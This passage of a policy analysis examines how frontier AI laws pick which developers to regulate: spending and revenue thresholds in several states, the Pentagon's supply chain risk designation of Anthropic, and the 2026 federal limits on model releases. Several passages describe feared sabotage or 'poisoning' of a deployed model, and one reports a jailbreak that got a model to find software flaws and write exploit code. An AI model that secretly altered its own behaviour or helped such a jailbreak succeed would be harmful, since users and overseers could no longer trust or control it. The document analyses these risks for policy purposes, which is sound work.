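Ball and Ramakrishnan made the case for this approach in a paper published in July 2025. Ball co-wrote it before he joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They argue that some serious risks at the frontier come from how a company operates rather than from the properties of any model, so a rule about models would not address them. For example, a company might guard a powerful training algorithm so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds strong models of its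 own. It might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such sabotage.

Other risks come from combinations of models. In one example, a developer has a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has some. Either might be fairly safe alone, but the two together might not be. A compute threshold could similarly miss a system of several hundred small models working in parallel, since each model may be below it.

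Ball and Ramakrishnan liken AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of what its maker does next, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. The bank comparison works well for a developer that runs its models on its own computers and keeps changing them, but badly for a model that anyone can download, which the developer can no more control than a drug maker can control a drug already on the shelf.

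Covering the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, so someone must decide which changes are substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found. A company covered because of its size also has the same duties whatever its tests show. If dangerous properties triggered the law, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

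### The billion-dollar trigger

Their sample statute covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The term means any activity intended to develop or train advanced AI models on extensive, diverse data. The activity must also have the "express or foreseeable aim" that a model will handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, solve problems in several fields, and adapt or reason at least as well as a typical person.

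The figure is only an illustration. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also consider counting only spending on compute, or combining a spending test with a compute threshold.

A company sets its research budget before it trains a model, so it can tell early whether the law will cover it. The group of companies at the frontier also changes more slowly than their models, so legislators would not have to update the trigger as often. Ball and Ramakrishnan put that group at five to ten firms in the United States. A startup with a $50 million research budget would fall far below the threshold, and the government could concentrate its few technical experts on the companies that matter most.

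Using a spending test assumes that the worst dangers appear first among the developers that spend the most. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous capabilities might spread to many developers behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer if this happens. They think strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty, so they favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. A spending test is therefore better suited to finding out what the leading companies are doing than to keeping a known capability out of the wrong hands.

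### The $500 million line in three states

California's SB 53 uses revenue to measure a developer's size. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "large frontier developer" as a developer above the compute threshold that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

| | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
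|---|---|---|
| Report on releasing a model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summarises risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | Not required | Must publish, follow and review it yearly |
| Risks from internal use | No regular report | Summary to the state, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incident | Must report | Must report |
| Staff who report dangers | No retaliation | Also an anonymous internal channel |
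| Civil penalty | None in this chapter | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row weakens the obligations in the rest of the middle column. A smaller developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law, but the chapter sets no fine for doing so. Legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". But a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has probably spent about $110 million on computing for that model alone. It can afford to file an incident report, and a modest fine for failing to file one would not threaten its business.

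According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns. That may have been a sensible compromise, but it is not evidence that developers become dangerous at $500 million.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports, and it replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers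 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

Illinois uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as New York but imposes a heavier duty. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on the result. New York legislators had dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules. The threshold is no better a sign of danger in Illinois than in New York, so Illinois needs to show that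 the audits prevent more harm.

### One developer under three tests

Larkfield is a hypothetical laboratory that starts with several billion dollars from investors and almost nothing to sell. After three years it stops training very large models and supports itself with revenue from its products. The table shows how three tests apply to Larkfield over time: a compute test (a new model above 10^26 operations), a revenue test (more than $500 million in the previous year) and Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test.

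| Year | Largest new model | Revenue | AI research spending | Compute test | Revenue test | Spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10^25 | $20 million | $1.3 billion | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2 × 10^26 | $150 million | $1.8 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | 3 × 10^26 | $700 million | $1.9 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | 3 × 10^25 | $1.1 billion | $0.6 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 3 × 10^25 | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion | No | Yes | No |

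The three tests never all give the same result for Larkfield. They would for an established leader that trains a huge model every year and sells it widely, so the choice of test matters mainly for newcomers and companies that change direction.

SB 53 uses both compute and revenue to define a large frontier developer. A company counts as a frontier developer if it "has trained" a frontier model, so Larkfield stays in that class after year 3. It becomes a large frontier developer in year 4, just after it stops training at the frontier. In years 2 and 3, while it is building its most powerful models, it has only the lighter duties and faces no civil penalty for ignoring them. This is partly because the test uses the previous year's revenue, and Larkfield doesn't pass $500 million until year 3.

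New York's original test would have covered Larkfield two years earlier. At $110 million per 10^26 operations, the run in year 2 cost about $220 million, more than twice the original threshold.

The spending test misses Larkfield in year 5, when it has cut its research budget but may still be running the model from year 3 and storing the files that a thief would want. A statute could cover any frontier developer that meets either the revenue or the spending test, which would include Larkfield from year 2 onwards. Dropping the compute condition would also cover Larkfield in year 1, when it already has algorithms worth stealing.

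### Who else the tests get wrong

Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic tests of company size. They point to DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential and potentially risky model, and note that even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by conventional measures such as head count. A generic test would also catch very large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

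SB 53 addresses the second problem by setting thresholds for both compute and revenue, so it doesn't cover a supermarket chain with a chatbot. This worsens the first problem, because each added condition exempts more developers. The combined test can still produce false positives, since a carmaker that trained one very large model to answer its engineers' questions would face the same safety framework requirement as OpenAI. A spending test has a different flaw, because a company can spend $1.2 billion on research and end up with a mediocre model.

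A small firm that adapts another developer's open model falls outside all three tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host or build on others' models are not frontier developers under New York law. Stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model might cost a few thousand dollars, and any size test low enough to cover the firm that did it would also cover thousands of harmless firms. It is better to intervene before the original developer publishes the model, based on what the model can do.

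According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws cover any developer, including a foreign one, whose models are accessible to people in those states. But a company with no American office or assets could publish its model and ignore a request for its accounts. Its spending may also be a misleading measure of the model's capability, because low wages, subsidised electricity or chips lent by a government would reduce the figure in the accounts without making the model less capable.

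### Affiliates, spin-offs and accounting

The simplest way to game a size test is to divide the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to try this, but say American law can already treat related companies as one, as banking regulation's common-control tests do. They also think evasion would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. That is plausible for the best-known laboratories, but less so for a company approaching $500 million in revenue that few people are watching. Their sample trigger doesn't add up the spending of related companies, so a legislature that adopted it would need to add that requirement.

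All three states count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A developer therefore cannot stay below the revenue threshold by moving sales into a subsidiary. The revenue of a technology company that earns $200 billion and owns 40% of a laboratory without controlling it does not count. If the company buys the rest, a laboratory above the compute threshold becomes a large frontier developer as soon as the sale closes, even though its models have not changed.

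California's affiliate rule applies to revenue but not to compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a sister company continues the training with another 5 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the statute, read literally, covers neither company because neither exceeded the threshold itself. A court might well reject that reading. New York and Illinois handle this case better because they define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert.

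A spin-off is harder to deal with. If a developer sells a model to an independent company, the buyer has not trained it and may not be a frontier developer. If the new company trains its own frontier model, it still has no revenue from the preceding year, so it starts as a small developer. New York requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of the model changes, so officials should at least learn of the sale. A private company must also list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, which helps officials identify who controls it.

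Accounting tricks are a bigger problem for a spending test than for a revenue test. A company has little reason to understate its revenue, because investors and lenders want to see it grow. Research spending is easier to relabel. A developer could classify a computing cluster as general infrastructure or accept discounted computing from an investor in exchange for shares. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger also includes what a company "plans" to spend, so it depends on the company's own budget, which the company can later revise. A statute could reduce these problems by valuing computing at market prices and requiring an auditor to certify the total.

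### Whether size is a fair basis

The usual defence of a size test is that large companies can afford to comply. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 1% of revenue from a company at the $500 million threshold and 25% from a company with $20 million. Applying the same rules to everybody would therefore favour established companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high threshold reduces the pressure towards market concentration.

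Revenue is an imperfect measure of ability to pay. A company with sales of $510 million and a loss of $1 billion may struggle to pay more than Larkfield did in year 1, when it had billions in the bank and almost no sales. Research spending is a better measure, since a company that can spend $1 billion on research can find another $5 million.

To a growing company, the test looks like a penalty for success. At $490 million in revenue it must produce a short report for each model, and at $510 million it must have a safety framework and, in Illinois, an annual audit, though its models may be no more dangerous. As with the compute threshold, it can dispute the figure but cannot argue that its models are not dangerous. Still, few companies would turn away $20 million in sales to save $5 million in compliance costs. The test also applies anew each year, so a company whose revenue falls below the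 threshold automatically stops counting as large, whereas the EU's presumption does not lapse automatically.

The opposite complaint, that size tests protect incumbents, is weaker but has some merit. Banks and government agencies may start to insist on buying from audited developers, and exempt companies would then have to pay for audits anyway. SB 53 also asks large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which the biggest companies are in the best position to shape. A challenger that has just crossed the threshold is most likely to suffer, because it has the least revenue over which to spread the cost. Raising the threshold to $500 million helped such challengers but exempted more developers from the heavier duties.

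The break-even rule can separate good reasons for an exemption from bad ones. Suppose the extra duties cost $5 million and avert $200 million of harm if the developer is dangerous. For a large company, they are worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 5/205, or about 2.4%. Now suppose a smaller developer has a 10% chance of abandoning a harmless model because of the burden, at a cost of $300 million. The expected cost of the duties is then $35 million, and the break-even probability rises to 35/235, or about 15%. If 10% of the developers in each group are dangerous, the state should impose the duties on the large ones and exempt the small ones.

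The exemption is justified only if the chance of abandonment is above about 6%. A chance that high is plausible for a startup with a few million dollars, but the compute threshold already excludes most of those startups. It is much less plausible for a developer that has just spent $110 million training a model and would have to abandon it to save $5 million.

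## The designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

A designation singles out one company, unlike a size test. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused a contract term. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully.

### From a contract dispute to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company had always prohibited the Pentagon from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement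 worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

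The government took four measures within a week.

| Measure | Whom it bound | What it barred | Final ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency | All use of Anthropic's technology, after a phase-out for some | Agencies may not carry it out (27 August) |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every company doing business with the military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | Unlawful (27 August) |
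| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Unlawful (27 August) |
| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Claude in the Pentagon's information systems | Upheld (25 September) |

Hegseth's post described the broadest restriction. Read literally, it meant that a firm selling boots to the Army could not use Claude to answer customer emails.

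Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin (2026), in San Francisco, suspended the first three measures while the case continued, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while that case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during a conflict.

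The Pentagon then reconsidered its decision and upheld it in June (MLex, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Judge Lin gave her final ruling for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but civilian agencies need not drop it, and contractors can use it in unrelated work.

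### What Congress meant to prevent

In 2010, Congress passed the provision that became § 3252 because it feared that a globalised electronics industry would expose military systems to counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

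Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute does not require advance notice to the supplier. Judge Lin thought this was presumably because most hostile suppliers would be foreign and have no right to due process.

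Lin found that Hegseth had not followed these steps. Neither the record nor his letters to Congress discussed alternatives. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating Anthropic's contract at the time. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on all commercial activity with the company.

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It requires similar written findings but also entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay. Its definition of risk is broader, covering sabotage by "any person", not just an adversary, and ending with "otherwise manipulate" where the older statute has "otherwise subvert".

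This difference may explain part of the disagreement between the courts. A company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks does manipulate how the model works, in a sense, even if it tells its customers. But Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

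### The evidence of danger

Michael made the government's case in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. Anthropic responded with sworn statements that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version first.

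The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of its model, but conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only difference was that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted Anthropic.

Judge Lin found no articulable basis for expecting sabotage and thought the government had not acted as if it expected any. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the military. On 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here". Officials later discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos.

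The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

Lin had considered what appear to be the same events and thought them minor. In the refusals she discussed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use while talking to a software vendor, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object.

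Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the September ruling. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

### What the company's identity stood for

The two courts largely assessed different dangers. Lin asked whether Anthropic might secretly sabotage its product, whereas the appeals court worried that Claude might not do a lawful task when the military needed it. Anthropic's public refusal suggests that the second danger is more likely and the first less likely.

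Anthropic's public refusal is poor evidence of sabotage, because a company planning to sabotage the military would do better to accept the contract quietly. Suppose an official starts with a 2% suspicion that Anthropic is a saboteur, and thinks a saboteur is half as likely as an honest company to refuse publicly. The refusal should lower the suspicion to about 1%. An official might reply that a company with strong moral objections is more likely to act on them in secret, which would raise the suspicion. But the government had no example of Anthropic doing so, and it did not claim that its audit of the company's existing technology had found any malicious changes.

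Officials also cannot easily tell whether a designation based on feared sabotage was a mistake. An honest supplier looks the same as a patient saboteur until the saboteur acts, and once the Pentagon has removed the software, officials can no longer see whether the supplier would have sabotaged it. They must rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of each model and records of who can change it.

The refusal is much better evidence that Claude may decline some military tasks, since Anthropic trains the model to follow principles the company chose. However, the Pentagon can test for this danger directly instead of relying on a proxy. It can give Claude and competing models the tasks it cares about and count how often each refuses. A supplier that signs the contract without complaint may still deliver a model that refuses more often, and a trigger based on Anthropic's identity would miss it.

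The government's argument about choosing its own suppliers doesn't depend on sabotage. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but the dispute was about the additional restrictions. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, and Lin's orders allowed the change.

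### How much restriction the evidence could support

Anthropic estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood. The break-even rule shows why it helps to assess the narrow and broad restrictions separately. In an invented example, keeping Claude out of national security systems costs $200 million and averts a $10 billion loss if Anthropic is a saboteur, so it breaks even when the probability of sabotage is about 2%. Extending the ban to civilian agencies and contractors' private business costs another $2 billion but averts only another $100 million, because a saboteur could do little more damage there, so the extension breaks even at about 95%.

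Lost revenue overstates the cost to society because competitors would gain many of the customers. Even if the real cost of the extension were a tenth as high, it would break even only at a probability of about 67%. A modest suspicion could therefore justify the narrow exclusion but not the broader measures, which are far from proportionate. If the danger is that Claude will refuse tasks, the narrow exclusion is even easier to justify because the probability is higher, though the loss from an occasional refusal is probably much smaller than $10 billion.

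### Retaliation

An official can use an identity trigger to punish a critic. This is much harder with a compute or revenue threshold, because one low enough to cover the critic usually covers other companies too, and they will object. Legislators can set a threshold that covers only one company, but they have to do it in public and persuade a majority.

Retaliation differs from an honest false positive, in which an official looks for danger and misjudges it. A retaliating official instead designates companies for their criticism. If critics are no more dangerous than other companies, the trigger's precision equals the base rate of dangerous companies, however carefully the official identifies critics.

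Punishing developers who speak up can also increase false negatives. Developers often know more than the government about where their models are unreliable, and they may keep quiet if they expect punishment. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government could then defend itself by showing that it would have taken the same measures without the speech. It argued that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without being punished, and that the measures came only after the company refused the contract term.

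Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, partly because no official had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. But timing alone can't show whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both. The wording and breadth of the measures are better evidence. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance". A ban on unrelated private business also does nothing to help the Pentagon replace a supplier that won't accept its terms.

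The D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The two rulings are partly compatible, because the appeals court reviewed only the § 4713 exclusion, while Lin's case also covered the two social media posts. But Lin also found retaliation in the § 3252 designation, which Hegseth made on the same day as the exclusion and in the same dispute. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

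### Notice before or after

Lin applied the three *Mathews* factors to decide whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. The company's interest was substantial because the government had damaged its reputation and made it ineligible for federal work. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures by then.

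The risk of error was serious. Michael's memo rested on a misunderstanding of how much control Anthropic has over a deployed model. Anthropic could have corrected the misunderstanding if it had seen the memo, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after suing.

Lin found that the government had no urgent reason to act without notice. Advance warning can be dangerous when the target might use the time to do harm, as when a terrorist group moves its money before the state can freeze it. But Hegseth had already threatened Anthropic with the designation on 24 February, and he planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. The government didn't need secrecy either, since it later filed the whole record publicly. Sending Anthropic a four-page memo and waiting a week for a reply would have burdened the government very little.

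The appeals court held that the Pentagon satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then giving the company a fair opportunity to contest it. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its brief to that court that it received a notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination itself until 19 March. The Pentagon itself then judged the company's objections and took until June to reject them. Independent review came from the courts. Lin acted within 17 days of the lawsuit, which prevented most of the harm, but the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to reach a final ruling and left the exclusion in force in the meantime.

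In August, a different panel of the same appeals court had given more procedural protection to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company", in an opinion by Judge Garcia (2026). According to Lin's summary of the ruling, the government must first notify such a company, disclose the unclassified evidence and allow a written reply, unless it shows a particular need for urgency. If the full court rehears Anthropic's case, it could decide whether an American AI developer is entitled to the same protections.

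### Nationality as the proxy

Under a law known as Section 1260H, the Pentagon must publish an annual list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Listed companies cannot get certain government contracts or financial assistance. The Pentagon added Tencent, which develops its own AI models, in January 2025. The 2026 list has more than twenty new parent companies, including prominent technology firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Other governments have restricted particular Chinese developers. Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025.

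Nationality is a proxy for the risk that a foreign government will make a company hand over data or tamper with its products. Officials can point to Chinese laws that oblige companies to assist the intelligence services, so the concern does not depend on whether a company's managers are hostile. This makes nationality less open to use for personal retaliation than the trigger for Anthropic's designation. But a company cannot change its nationality by behaving well, and an honest company may struggle to prove that it would resist a government order it has never received.

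The Section 1260H list requires more than Chinese ownership, and courts have begun to examine the evidence for individual listings. On 7 August a federal judge suspended the listing of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company, because all three of the Pentagon's reasons were factually deficient (Ropes & Gray, 2026). WuXi is probably a false positive, although the ruling is preliminary and weak reasons do not prove that a company is harmless. In a case brought by the drone maker DJI, Garcia's opinion upheld part of the lower court's decision for the Pentagon, reversed part and sent the case back.

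A developer's nationality can be a poor guide to how dangerous a particular use of its AI model is. DeepSeek's own app stores users' data in China. If an American company downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it on its own servers, DeepSeek does not receive the data, though the model could still contain hidden flaws. A ban on everything DeepSeek makes treats these two cases alike, while a rule about where data goes, combined with testing of the model, would distinguish them.

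## The 2026 federal restrictions on new model releases

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, which was another way of making nationality a trigger. Two weeks later OpenAI held back a model at the White House's request. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, but the government has never published the standard it applied in either case.

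### From Mythos to the framework

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking skills, and shared it with selected partners instead of the public, The Information reported. The Trump administration had earlier removed Biden-era rules requiring safety reviews of frontier models, according to Semafor, but it then drafted an executive order to give the government early access to such models. One draft asked developers for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump called off a signing planned for 21 May because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, PBS reported. The order he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days.

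| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary review |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
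| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly |
| 4 August | White House officials review the framework with companies but do not publish it |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord |
| 3 December | The six companies agree to deadlines for carrying it out |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic gave the public version, Fable, much stronger safeguards and supplied Mythos only to partners who defend computer systems. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

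According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way past a model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

OpenAI gave 20 partners a preview of GPT-5.6, Quartz (2026) reported, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then ran more tests. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

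### What set off each restriction

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses a capability threshold. Officials must develop a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The order does not give a numerical threshold, list test tasks or name a model for comparison. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

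Under the order, the review starts 30 days before a model is released to "other trusted partners", whereas *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) describes it as starting 30 days before full public release. A developer that spent a month testing the model with those partners before the public launch would have to approach the government about two months before that launch.

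Neither restriction in June resulted from a published decision under this process, which officials had 60 days to build. Lutnick sent his letter ten days into that period. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reported. The practical trigger seems to have been the Amazon report, so a successful jailbreak apparently served as the proxy for a foreign attack.

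The trigger for GPT-5.6 was its resemblance to a rival's product. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* supports the comparison. It reports that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while using about a third as many output tokens. But nobody outside the government knows how close to Mythos a model must come to trigger intervention.

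The August framework apparently uses another definition. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. The government has not disclosed which "trusted partners" get early access. The Next Web reported that officials have classified the coverage threshold and decline to publish the framework itself, although it is unclassified.

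### Voluntary review or de facto licensing

The administration denies that it licenses models. After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on GPT-5.6 reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies alone decide when to release a model and that any testing with the government is voluntary. The official also pointed to the June order, whose section on model review does not authorise a mandatory licence.

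That clause only prevents officials from using the review provisions to create a licensing system. The order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and Commerce relied on one of them ten days later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway, S&P Global (2026) reported.

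Critics on the left and right both describe this arrangement as de facto licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the program is voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime", according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

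The word "licensing" is literally accurate for Anthropic, because the letter told the company to apply for an export licence. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the White House's request, but it had just watched its main competitor lose two products overnight, and Kessler's remark makes it hard to describe that choice as free. The informal request also leaves OpenAI in a worse procedural position than a formal licensing system would, because a company can challenge the denial of a licence but has no decision to appeal once it agrees to a request.

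The Center for American Progress goes further, saying the administration is punishing companies that do not comply. The evidence for this is weaker. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the government, so the June letter does not look like a penalty for avoiding review. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* reports speculation that officials singled out Anthropic because of its earlier designation as a supply chain risk. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against that, because it also held back a competitor with similar capabilities, though less forcefully.

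Kessler said that Commerce acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", but declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He also said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

### How much secrecy the reasons justify

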